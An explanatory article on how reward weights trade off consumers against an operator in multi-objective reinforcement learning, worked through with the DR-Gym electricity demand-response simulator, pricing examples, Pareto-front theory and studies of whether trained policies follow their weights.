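# Reward weights between consumers and operators in multi-objective reinforcement learning

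## What does it mean to weigh consumers against an operator in a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The reward for a board game is easy to write because winning is the only aim. A company that uses the method to set prices, offer credit or rank videos has at least two aims, because it wants to make money and it (or its regulator) wants customers to do reasonably well. The common solution is to measure both, multiply each by a number called the reward weight, and add the results. Training then favours whatever behaviour makes the sum large. The weights act as an exchange rate between the operator's profit and the consumers' benefit, and someone has to choose them, usually before anyone has seen the behaviour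 they produce.

An electricity utility is a convenient example because both sides of the exchange are in dollars. *Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DR-Gym, a simulator of a utility that buys power on a volatile wholesale market and sells it to 50 residential buildings at a fixed retail rate of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). When power is scarce, the utility can offer households a bill credit for using less, which is called demand response. The paper is motivated by Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when Texas wholesale prices stayed at their cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for more than 72 hours and some residential customers faced bills above $10,000. Texas has since banned residential plans that tied bills directly to wholesale prices.

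### One simulated hour

In each hour of DR-Gym, the program receives the state, a list of 32 numbers describing the situation. These include the time of day, total demand, the wholesale price with a short forecast, the temperature and the money left for credits. The list includes individual loads for only ten of the 50 buildings, and the rest appear only in the total. The program then picks an action, which is a credit between $0 and $0.10 per kWh. Training changes the policy, the rule that links states to actions. The simulator works out how the households respond, computes the reward and moves to the next hour. Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process.

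The four household types range from "price-sensitive" households, which make up 30% of the population and cut their load by 20% on average when they accept an offer, to "reluctant" ones, which make up 15% and cut it by 8%. Each consecutive request lowers the chance that a household accepts the next one. The authors put average acceptance at about 65% for a credit of $0.05. Their formula for acceptance seems to contain a misprint, because as printed it gives about 35% at that credit and makes households slightly less willing to accept as the credit grows. The demand profiles come from CityLearn, an older building simulator. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note in an appendix that its data cover only five buildings.

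Wholesale prices range from $0.02 to $9.50 per kWh. They follow a daily pattern with random drift, and occasionally a "spike storm" interrupts the pattern for about seven hours. The utility's total credits cannot exceed a daily budget, which averages $100, and 95% of any unspent money carries over to the next day. Paying the maximum credit all day would cost about $240, so a policy has to choose when to spend the budget.

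The problem calls for reinforcement learning rather than a simple hourly calculation because a credit at noon uses up budget that may be needed in the evening, tires the households, and lowers their consumption for some hours afterwards. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At an illustrative 0.99 per hour, a reward one day away counts for about 79% of an immediate one.

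### The utility's account and the households' account

DR-Gym keeps track of money with two formulas:

Revenue = (retail rate − credit − wholesale price) × demand

Consumer cost = (retail rate − credit) × demand

The first formula subtracts both the credit and the wholesale price because the utility pays both, so what the authors call revenue is closer to a profit margin. "Demand" means consumption after any reduction. The formulas apply the credit to every kilowatt-hour sold, although according to the accompanying text, the utility pays credits to the customers who accept.

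The table below is an illustration calculated from these formulas, not a result from the paper. It assumes that demand in the hour is 100 kWh, about the simulator's average for 50 buildings, and that demand drops 10% when the utility offers $0.05, which is roughly what the reported acceptance rate and household types imply.

| Hour | Credit per kWh | Utility's revenue | Households' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
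| Ordinary (wholesale price $0.08) | none | $7.00 | $15.00 |
| Ordinary (wholesale price $0.08) | $0.05 | $1.80 | $9.00 |
| Spike (wholesale price $2.00) | none | −$185.00 | $15.00 |
| Spike (wholesale price $2.00) | $0.05 | −$171.00 | $9.00 |

Because the retail rate is fixed, the utility bears the price spike and the households pay the same in both hours. In the spike hour the credit helps both parties, since every kilowatt-hour the households forgo spares the utility a large loss. The weights matter in hours like the ordinary one, when the credit costs the utility $5.20 and saves the households $6.00.

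### From two accounts to one number

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a vector reward, which gives a list of numbers at each step, one for each objective, instead of a single number. Adding up the discounted vectors over time gives every policy a list of totals. Policies cannot always be ranked by these totals, because one may do better for the utility and another for the households. Without further information, neither counts as best.

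A policy can still be ruled out if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the table's spike hour, offering no credit is ruled out this way, at least in terms of money. The remaining policies form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Both choices in the ordinary hour are on the front.

Picking one policy from the front requires judging how much each objective matters. Linear scalarisation expresses that judgment by multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results into a single reward that any standard algorithm can maximise. Hayes and colleagues object to how engineers usually choose the weights. An engineer guesses them, trains a policy, and keeps adjusting them and retraining until the behaviour seems acceptable. This way, the engineer makes trade-offs that somebody else should make, such as a government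 in the case of a water reservoir, and sees only the few policies that the chosen weights produced.

Weighted sums of this kind appeared in electricity pricing before DR-Gym. Song and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Optimal Pricing of Demand Response*, train a policy that sets retail prices for individual customers hour by hour. Their reward has a single dial, ρ, between the two parties:

Reward = ρ × provider's profit − (1 − ρ) × customers' cost

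The reward counts only the provider's profit at ρ = 1 and only the customers' cost at ρ = 0. The customers' cost is the sum of their electricity bill and a "dissatisfaction cost" for electricity they wanted but gave up because of the price. Doubling this shortfall more than doubles the dissatisfaction cost.

### DR-Gym's reward, term by term

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use four terms. With the weights from their experiments, the reward for one hour is:

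Reward = 0.01 × (0.3 × revenue per building − 0.5 × consumer cost per building − 0.2 × grid stress − 0.3 × change in risk)

The factor of 0.01 only rescales the total. Revenue is the one term that adds to the reward; the other three subtract from it.

- **Revenue (0.3) and consumer cost (0.5)** are the two accounts above, divided by the number of buildings. Both are in dollars, so their weights compare directly.
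- **Grid stress (0.2)** is an average of three indicators, for high demand, high wholesale prices and extreme temperatures. It has no unit. A weight of 0.2 on stress is therefore not "less than half" of a weight of 0.5 on dollars in any useful sense.
- **Risk (0.3)** is optional, and the user can choose the measure. The authors use CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average of the worst outcomes, here the bills of the most heavily charged households. The term enters as the change since the previous hour.

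In the ordinary hour from the table, the utility earns $0.14 per building without a credit and the households pay $0.30. If we leave out stress, risk and the factor of 0.01, the reward is 0.3 × 0.14 − 0.5 × 0.30 = −0.108. With the credit it is about −0.079, so at these weights paying the credit gives a higher reward in this hour.

The program receives only the total reward, which doesn't show whether a policy scored well because it serves everyone tolerably or because one party's gains outweigh another's losses. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend reporting each component of the reward separately in evaluations. They add that in many applications the result for the worst-off user may matter more than the average.

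### What DR-Gym's authors claim about the weights

The paper's closing Broader Impact Statement warns that an agent trained in DR-Gym could in principle serve to maximise the utility's revenue "at the expense of consumer welfare if reward weights are misconfigured". To ensure that consumer welfare has priority, the authors "strongly recommend" a weight on consumer cost at least as large as the weight on revenue. Their own weights, 0.5 on consumer cost and 0.3 on revenue, follow this recommendation. They also describe the risk term as "an additional structural guard" against policies that improve the average outcome while leaving some consumers exposed to very high bills.

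### A wrong weight, a missing objective, a bad measure

Calling a weight misconfigured means comparing it with a correct one. Research on reward design makes this comparison explicit by distinguishing the proxy reward, which the system trains on, from the true reward, which is what the designers or the affected people care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, train each policy on a proxy and then score it on the true reward, which they know because they wrote it for their simulations. Defining the true reward is harder for a utility because its shareholders and customers would write different ones, and a weight that is right under the shareholders' reward may be wrong under the customers'. Anyone who claims that a weight harms consumers needs to state whose true reward they are using.

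A proxy can differ from the true reward in several ways. Pan and colleagues call it misweighting when the proxy contains the right objectives but gets their relative importance wrong. Their example is a traffic controller that should reduce both commuting time and hard acceleration, which increases carbon emissions. If the weight on acceleration is too low, the controller allows too much pollution for a small gain in speed. The warning about DR-Gym describes a fault of this type, in which revenue and consumer cost are both present but their weights are wrong.

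A reward can also omit an objective altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In one of their examples, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. The model assumes that all attributes draw on limited resources, such as users' attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of such a proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as an omitted attribute still holds some resources, moving them to an included one raises the proxy. They note that this result alone does not show that people end up worse off, which depends on further conditions.

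DR-Gym's printed reward has no term like Song and Zhao's dissatisfaction cost. Of the $6.00 the households save in the table's ordinary hour, $1.50 is the price of electricity they went without. The reward counts that $1.50 as pure gain, whether they postponed a load of laundry or sat in the heat without air conditioning.

Finally, an objective can be present but badly measured. Pan and colleagues give the examples of a city that wants short commutes but rewards high average speed, and one that monitors speed only on highways and so pushes congestion into local streets. The demand indicator in DR-Gym's grid-stress term has the same problem on a small scale. As printed, it climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few kilowatt-hours on either side of 100. A demand of 110 kWh works out to more than 0.999 of the maximum, so the indicator barely distinguishes it from a demand of 400 kWh.

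The line between a missing objective and a bad measure is not sharp. Pan and colleagues put both the speed example and a pandemic policy whose proxy ignores political cost in one category, "ontological" misspecification. One could also say either that DR-Gym omits discomfort or that it measures consumer welfare poorly, using the bill where an economist would use consumer surplus (what consumers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid). In practice, it matters more to distinguish misweighting from the other faults, because it is the only one that better weights can fully repair. Raising DR-Gym's consumer weight from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the reward for low bills, including those that are low because a household has gone without.

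## How do the weights decide which policy is learned?

The simplest case to work through is a company with a single decision, its price. Each unit costs the company c to supply. At price p customers buy q units, and they buy fewer as the price rises. A learning system sets the price and receives this reward:

Reward = w_C × consumer surplus + w_R × profit

Here w_C is the weight on consumers and w_R is the weight on the operator. Only their ratio matters, because doubling both doubles the reward of every price without changing their ranking. With enough training, the system should settle on the price with the highest reward, which can be found with calculus. The derivation below and later calculations without a cited source are illustrations, not findings from the cited papers.

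### The best price for a given ratio

Suppose the company raises its price by one cent. Customers lose a cent on each of the q units they buy. The company gains that cent, but it also loses some sales, and each lost sale costs it the margin p − c. Let s be the number of units that customers stop buying per dollar of price increase. At the best price, a small change no longer improves the reward, so the company's weighted gain equals the customers' weighted loss:

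w_R × (q − s × (p − c)) = w_C × q

Rearranging gives the markup over cost as a share of the price:

(p − c) / p = (1 − w_C/w_R) / elasticity

Elasticity is s × p / q, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If consumers have no weight, the pricing rule is the standard one for a monopolist. Equal weights make the markup zero, so the company sells at cost. If consumers have more weight than profit, the best price is below cost.

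Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs $20 to supply. The price that maximizes the weighted reward is then (120 − 100 × w_C/w_R) / (2 − w_C/w_R).

| w_C/w_R | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60.00 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| 0.5 | $46.67 | 53.3 | $1,422 | $1,422 | $2,844 |
| 1 | $20.00 | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 |
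| 1.2 | $0.00 | 100 | $5,000 | −$2,000 | $3,000 |

Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 costs the company $178 and gives customers $622. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 gives customers another $1,778 but costs the company its remaining $1,422 of profit. At a ratio of 1.2, the product is free. Compared with equal weights, customers gain $1,800 and the company loses $2,000. The loss is larger than the gain because customers now take units that are worth less to them than the $20 each costs to supply. The company would also need a subsidy to stay in business, which the reward doesn't account for.

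Because the formula includes elasticity, one pair of weights can lead to very different markups for two groups of customers. At a ratio of 0.5, customers with an elasticity of 4 face a markup of 12.5% of the price, while customers with an elasticity of 1 face a markup of 50%. People who can't easily cut back pay more, even though the reward gives a dollar of their surplus the same weight as anyone else's. This matters for systems that set a separate price for each customer, like the one Song and Zhao trained. The same pattern appears in Ramsey pricing, a rule for public monopolies that must cover their fixed costs, but there the amount of money the monopoly has to raise determines the ratio of weights.

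### When money only changes hands

Now suppose the company can send each customer a rebate between $0 and $100, and the rebate has no effect on what anyone buys. A rebate of T dollars adds T to the customer's side and subtracts T from the company's side, so it changes the reward by

(w_C − w_R) × T

This expression is linear in T. If w_C is smaller than w_R, the best rebate is $0, and if w_C is larger, it is $100. If the weights are equal, every rebate gives the same reward. When the ratio w_C/w_R rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the best rebate therefore goes from $0 to $100, whereas the best price in the earlier example only falls from $20.79 to $19.19.

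The two cases differ in how much it costs the company to make customers a dollar better off. At a price of $60, lowering the price slightly costs almost nothing because new sales make up for the smaller margin. At $46.67, each dollar that customers gain costs the company 50 cents. At $20 it costs a dollar, and at a price of zero it costs $1.20. The best price is the one at which this cost equals the ratio of the weights, so the best price changes gradually as the ratio changes. A rebate costs the company exactly one dollar per dollar of benefit, whatever its size, so no intermediate amount is the single best choice.

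The switching point is the ratio at which the best policy changes from one kind to another. It is 1 for a pure rebate, but a credit in DR-Gym is partly a rebate and partly a payment for using less electricity, so its switching point may differ from 1.

### The same weight in different units

The two examples measure both sides in dollars. If the company recorded its profit in cents and kept the same weights, the profit figure would be 100 times larger, and a ratio of 1 would act like a ratio of 0.01.

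*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) tests this effect directly, in ordinary optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. The experiment combined a primary and a secondary loss (a number to minimise) with the weight fixed at 0.5, and multiplied the secondary loss by factors from one ten-thousandth to one million. In its original units, the secondary loss ended at 18.5 with the smallest factor and at practically zero with the largest. The result moved across the entire Pareto front although the weight stayed the same. Another method, which first brings the objectives' gradients to a common scale, gave almost the same result at every factor.

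DR-Gym mixes units in this way. Take a household that uses 48 kWh a day, which is the simulator's average of about 2 kWh an hour, with a wholesale price of 8 cents and no credit. The utility earns 7 cents on each kilowatt-hour and the household pays 15. Leaving out the risk term and the overall factor of 0.01, one day adds up as follows:

| Term | Amount per day | Weight | Contribution to the reward |
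|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.36 | 0.3 | +1.01 |
| Consumer cost | $7.20 | 0.5 | −3.60 |
| Grid stress | about 4 (sum of 24 hourly scores) | 0.2 | −0.80 |

The stress figure assumes mild weather and total demand above 100 kWh for half the day. If Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues had used total dollars for the 50 buildings instead of dollars per building, the two money terms would be 50 times larger and grid stress would hardly affect the reward, even with the same weights.

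### What a term can change

A term's influence on the learned policy depends on how much the term can change from one policy to another. Training compares policies, so any part of the reward that is the same under every policy doesn't affect which one is learned. The size of a term is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

The household's bill contributes 3.60 a day, but most of that is beyond the utility's control. An average budget of $100 a day for 50 households allows $2 of credits each, which can change the bill term by about 1.00 a day, not counting what households save by using less.

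The effect of the stress term depends on the level of demand. The stress score gives a weight of 0.5 to the wholesale price, 0.3 to demand and 0.2 to temperature. The policy can't change the weather, and its credits barely affect the wholesale price, so it can lower the score mainly through demand, whose indicator reacts only close to 100 kWh. Suppose again that a credit of $0.05 in an ordinary hour lowers demand by 10%. If demand falls from 105 to 94.5 kWh, the lower stress score improves the reward by about 0.059, while the two money terms together improve it by 0.030. If demand falls from 140 to 126 kWh, the stress score does not change. The stress term's weight of 0.2 therefore dominates the decision in some hours and has no effect in others, which the list of weights does not show.

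### Putting the terms on a common scale

An obvious remedy is to rescale every objective before weighting it. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a case where this helped in training a language model with two rewards. One reward, based on how well an answer agrees with the model's other answers, lies between 0 and 1. The other measures the model's confidence, and its scale depends on the size of the vocabulary. When the researchers combined the raw rewards, the confidence reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten and the model's accuracy suffered. They then standardised each reward separately, subtracting its average over a group of answers to the same question and dividing by its spread, and gave each a weight of 0.5.

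Dividing by the spread can distort the weights when the objectives already share a unit. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that adding the weighted objectives first and normalising the sum afterwards preserves their relative weights. Normalising each objective separately divides each weight by that objective's spread. If the spreads differ, this changes the relative weights, even when they were set equal, unless a single objective has all the weight. The spread also depends on the current policy, so the effective weights can shift during training without anyone choosing the change.

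In DR-Gym, wholesale price spikes reduce revenue but don't change the retail rate. Suppose revenue varies ten times as much as bills across a group of simulated days. Normalising each term separately would then raise the effective ratio of consumer weight to revenue weight from 1.67 to 16.7. Separate normalisation makes sense for grid stress, but revenue and bills are both in dollars, and normalising them separately would lose the direct comparison between them.

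### Outcomes that no weights select

Choosing weights also assumes that some set of weights leads to the desired outcome. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) gives a small counterexample, in which a submarine seeks a high treasure value in few moves. It can collect a near treasure worth 1 in three moves, a middle one worth 26.25 in five, or a far one worth 100 in seven. If these are the only options, all three are on the Pareto front, because a more valuable treasure always takes more moves.

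Nguyen notes that no positive weights make the middle treasure the best choice. The middle treasure beats the near one only if a move is worth less than about 12.6 units of treasure, because it takes two more moves and yields 25.25 more units. It beats the far one only if a move is worth more than about 36.9 units, because the far one takes another two moves and yields 73.75 more. No value satisfies both conditions, so as the value of a move rises past 24.75, the best choice switches directly from the far treasure to the near one. Such a front is called non-convex, and many papers on multi-objective learning cite this gap as the main weakness of linear scalarisation.

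Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that every outcome on the Pareto front is optimal under some weights. This is compatible with Nguyen's example because the two allow different policies. Nguyen's example considers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, while Lu, Herman and Yu also allow stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities. A submarine that flips a coin between the near and far treasures collects 50.5 on average in an average of five moves. The middle treasure also takes five moves but is worth only 26.25, so it is no longer on the front when coin flips are allowed, and the proof does not require any weights to make it optimal.

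Stochastic policies can reach the average outcomes that lie between those of deterministic policies. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), the average outcomes of all policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and deterministic policies can reach each of its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that a policy can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the front by randomising in at most one state. These results, like those of Lu, Herman and Yu, apply to problems in which the designer cares about averages. Choosing between two policies by coin flip may yield an average of 50.5 units of treasure, but no single trip delivers that amount. Similarly, a utility that alternates at random between a generous and a stingy policy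 may have a moderate average, but its customers still face the stingy policy on some days.

### One weight for a whole segment

Even with convexity, the weights may not give precise control over the policy. If they make a move worth exactly 24.75 units of treasure, the near treasure, the far treasure and every random mixture of them have the same weighted sum, so the reward does not favour a 50–50 mixture over a 90–10 one. At any other value, one of the two pure choices has the highest sum. Lu, Herman and Yu describe a general pattern in which almost all weights lead to a corner of the front, and the rare weights that fit an edge fit every point on it equally well, so the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. The earlier rebate example follows this pattern because its entire front is one straight line. The front in the pricing example is curved, so each ratio of weights has its own best price.

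Lu, Herman and Yu add a small bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus rounds off the flat sides, so the best outcome moves continuously as the weights change. In tests on simulated walking robots, with five training runs per method, their method outperformed two earlier approaches based on linear weights. But the bonus distorts the original problem, and on one robot the largest of four bonus strengths lowered the final performance. Concave welfare functions, which count each additional dollar of benefit less than the one before, can also replace a jump with a gradual change.

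Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that stochastic policies do not remove the limitations of fixed weights in training language models, because the relation between a network's parameters and its results on each objective is highly non-convex. This is true of neural networks in general, but it doesn't conflict with the theorem, because such a relation can still produce a convex set of outcomes. Non-convexity can prevent training from finding the best policy, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent that policy. The gains they report from adjusting weights during training are therefore better evidence of difficulties in training than of outcomes that fixed weights could never reach.

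Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much weighted sums miss when the policies are deterministic. They used a larger version of the treasure problem, with ten outcomes on its front, trained a system separately for each of 11 weightings in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. Linear weights found only the two extreme outcomes. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of many trade-offs at once instead of adding the objectives up, found nine. The hypervolume, the usual summary score for such sets, reflected little of this difference. Linear weights scored 777.66, or 97% of the full front's 801.84, despite missing eight of the ten outcomes.

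In a second test, with three objectives and 64 weightings, the ranking changed. Shah and Jeewa's results table lists 12 distinct solutions for linear weights and 9 for Chebyshev, while their text gives 14 and 11. On either count, most weightings repeated a solution another had found or found none worth keeping, so trying many weights did not produce as many alternatives. The test doesn't show how many solutions the weights missed, because the problem's true front is unknown and Pareto Q-learning could not handle its size.

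### Do trained policies follow their weights?

If policies are perfectly optimised, raising the weight on consumers and changing nothing else cannot lower the consumers' total reward under the best policy. If the total did fall, the old policy would be better for consumers than the new one. The old policy was already at least as good overall under the old weights, so the higher consumer weight would put it ahead, and the new policy could not be the best. This guarantee covers only what the reward measures, such as the bill.

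Real training stops short of the optimum, and the weights can have little effect on which policy is learned. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In the runs with GRPO, a common training algorithm, they gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, one third or 0.25. Average accuracy was 0.832, 0.832 and 0.837, respectively. Halving the weight barely changed accuracy, possibly because the objectives hardly conflict in this task or because one policy is close to the best for all three weightings.

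*GDPO* (2026), which also covers training with several rewards, attributes some failures to differences in difficulty. If one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Giving the harder objective a much larger weight may help, but not always. In the paper's experiments, it worked better to give the easier reward only when the model also succeeded at the harder objective, and the model's behaviour then followed the weights more closely.

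*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct test of whether weights control behaviour. The researchers studied policies that receive the weights as an input, so a user can change the weights without retraining. They used Tetris, a many-player version of Snake, and a team battle game. For each game, they trained 30 copies of each algorithm from different random starting points and kept the best run. They then ran the adjustable policy with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. For each objective, they computed the Spearman correlation between its weight and its score, which is 1 if a higher weight always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

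| Game | Objective | Correlation between weight and score |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | 0.959 |
| Snake | Eat food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eat the remains of other snakes | −0.655 |
| Battle game | Gain experience | 0.737 |
| Battle game | Avoid dying | 0.520 |
| Battle game | Destroy towers | 0.056 |

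In Tetris, all the weights worked as intended. In Snake, agents with a higher weight on eating remains tended to eat less of them, a statistically significant correlation. The weights on food in Snake and on towers in the battle game had no reliable effect. These results come from the best of 30 runs, so the weights may influence behavior less reliably in a typical run.

The authors suspect that the reward for eating remains was badly designed. It was worth 0.01 per event, against 0.1 for food and a penalty of 1 for a collision, so it was plausibly too small, but they did not test this. Reward size alone cannot explain all the results in the table, because the weight on destroying a tower had almost no effect even though the reward was 4.53, about 2,700 times the reward for gaining experience. The guarantee for optimised policies does not strictly apply to Snake either, because 256 snakes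 share the grid and each one's best behaviour depends on what the others do.

Standard scores would not have revealed any of this. In the battle game, an ordinary policy that ignores the weights scored higher than the adjustable policy (2.31 versus 1.69) on expected utility, a common measure of how well a set of solutions could serve different preferences. The measure assumes that the best available solution is used for each preference, even if the weights would not select it. To find out what a weight on consumers does in a trained system, an evaluator has to change the weight and measure the effect on consumers.

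## Is it enough to weight consumers at least as heavily as the operator?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recommend a consumer weight, w_C, at least as large as the revenue weight, w_R. To test this rule, we can substitute DR-Gym's formulas for revenue and consumer cost into its reward. Leaving out the stress and risk terms and the constant factors, each kilowatt-hour the utility sells adds this amount to the reward:

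(w_R − w_C) × (retail rate − credit) − w_R × wholesale price

Suppose first that a credit has no effect on how much electricity households use. Each extra cent of credit then changes the reward per kilowatt-hour by w_C − w_R cents. If consumers have the larger weight, the best policy pays as much credit as the budget allows. If revenue has the larger weight, it pays none, and if the weights are equal, the credit doesn't affect the reward. The best policy therefore switches at the rule's threshold, a weight ratio of 1, as it does for a pure rebate.

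### The switching point when households respond

Households in DR-Gym use less when they accept a credit, which lowers the switching point. In the earlier example, demand for the hour is 100 kWh and a credit of $0.05 reduces it by 10%. The credit saves the households $6.00 whatever the wholesale price. It costs the utility $6.00 minus the wholesale cost of the 10 kWh it no longer buys. The switching point is the utility's loss divided by the households' saving.

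| Wholesale price per kWh | Effect of the credit on the utility | Credit raises the reward if w_C/w_R is above |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | −$5.80 | 0.97 |
| $0.08 | −$5.20 | 0.87 |
| $0.24 | −$3.60 | 0.60 |
| $0.60 | $0.00 | 0 |
| $2.00 | +$14.00 | any ratio |

When the ratio of consumer weight to operator weight is below 1, the decision to pay a credit depends on the wholesale price and on how strongly households respond. Above 1, a credit raises the reward in every hour, even if nobody uses less electricity. The rule is therefore a cautious way to make sure that the utility pays credits.

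It also implies that, at DR-Gym's own weights of 0.3 and 0.5, the best policy spends the whole budget. The stress and risk terms strengthen this result, since credits lower both demand and bills. Yet the policy that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained used 72–85% of the daily budget, while a constant credit of $0.05 used all of it. They take this as a sign that the trained policy is selective. Under the printed formulas, though, spending the rest would have raised the reward, because each training episode lasted only one day and left no later day to save for. Either training stopped short of the optimum or the code differs from the formulas. The budget figures may also be unreliable, because the paper lists "< 40%" for a policy that never pays credits and should use nothing.

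### What happens if the weights are swapped

If someone swapped the two money weights, giving revenue 0.5 and consumer cost 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6, and the $0.05 credit in the example would raise the reward only when the wholesale price is above $0.24. DR-Gym's regular daily prices are $0.05–0.09 off-peak, $0.10–0.14 in the intermediate hours and $0.14–0.22 at the peak. Unless random drift pushed the price above $0.24, the best policy would withhold credits in ordinary hours. On a day without a price spike, households could lose the entire credit budget, which averages $2 per household.

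The same policy can look generous during a price spike. At a wholesale price of $1 per kWh, each kilowatt-hour adds −0.47 to the reward without a credit and −0.49 with the full credit of $0.10. The full credit still gives a higher total reward than no credit if it cuts demand by more than about 4.1%. If it cuts demand by 10%, it does so at any wholesale price above $0.42 per kWh.

Fatigue can change this result. In DR-Gym, repeated requests can reduce a household's chance of accepting to 30% of its starting level. A 10% cut would then shrink to 3%, and the full credit would pay off only above about $1.35. This estimate ignores any lasting effect of earlier credits.

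Swapped weights therefore do most of their harm in hours that get little attention. DR-Gym includes a seven-day stress test modelled on Winter Storm Uri, with frequent price spikes. A policy with swapped weights could pay large credits for much of that test and none in an ordinary week.

### A lower bill can leave a household worse off

When consumers are weighted at least as heavily as the operator, the first part of the formula is zero or negative, and the second part is negative whenever the wholesale price is above zero. Every kilowatt-hour sold at such a price therefore lowers the reward, even in the cheapest hours. At a wholesale price of $0.02 and DR-Gym's own weights, a kilowatt-hour sold without a credit lowers the reward by 0.036. A household may use that kilowatt-hour to cook dinner or heat a bedroom, which could be worth far more to it than the $0.15 it pays, but the reward includes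 only the payment.

Consumer surplus would count both the value of electricity to consumers and what they pay for it. In *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, Wei and Zou (2025) distinguish access (how many consumers get the product) from affordability (the price paid by those who buy it). Household bills don't separate the two, because a bill falls both when electricity gets cheaper, which improves affordability, and when people stop using it, which reduces access.

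In DR-Gym this flaw does limited harm because the program can only offer credits, which households can refuse. A program that sets the retail price could do much more harm with the same reward. The next table uses the company from the pricing example, which sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars and whose product costs $20 per unit to supply. Both rewards weight profit at 0.3 and consumers at 0.5, so both follow the rule.

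| Price | Units sold | Reward if consumers' weight applies to their bill | Reward if it applies to their surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | −600 | 1,900 |
| $20 | 80 | −800 | 1,600 |
| $60 | 40 | −720 | 880 |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bill-based reward is highest at a price of $100, where nobody buys anything and the total bill is zero. The surplus-based reward is highest when the product is free.

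Measuring surplus also changes the case for credits. In the ordinary hour with a wholesale price of $0.08, the households' bill falls by $6.00. They were willing to pay $0.15 for each of the 10 kWh they give up, which means the electricity was worth at least $1.50 to them. Their surplus therefore rises by at most $4.50, while the credit costs the utility $5.20. The two parties together lose at least $0.70, because the households give up electricity that was worth more to them than it cost to supply. With surplus in the reward, the switching point in this hour is at least 1.16 instead of 0.87.

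### When a missing objective causes harm

DR-Gym's reward omits the value of using electricity. Under the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mentioned earlier, a machine optimising an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its lower limit if the process converges. The theorem holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each included attribute, which includes every weighted sum with positive weights. No choice of positive weights on the included attributes can therefore protect the omitted ones.

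Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this can look like success at first, using a recommender whose proxy covers revenue and engagement quality but not diversity or well-being. The true utility is the sum of all four values, and the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. In their simulation of the optimisation, the true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. They find an eventual loss whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

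The following numbers, which are not from the paper, show why. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. The total starts at 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy raises the total until it peaks at 20, when all four values are 5. The proxy keeps rising after that, so the machine continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

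A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below that level if the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, provided the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

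Both conditions matter in practice. In the numerical example, the loss stops at a total of 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. DR-Gym has a similar floor because a household cuts its load by at most half in any hour and can decline to cut it at all. A program that could switch off heating remotely would have a much lower floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave all omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They consider this hard to achieve because the designer would have to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. The second is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough between revisions, and always has a proxy that covers whatever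 currently matters most per unit of resources. An electricity utility, for example, could add indoor temperature to the reward once households start going cold to earn credits.

### The average hides who pays

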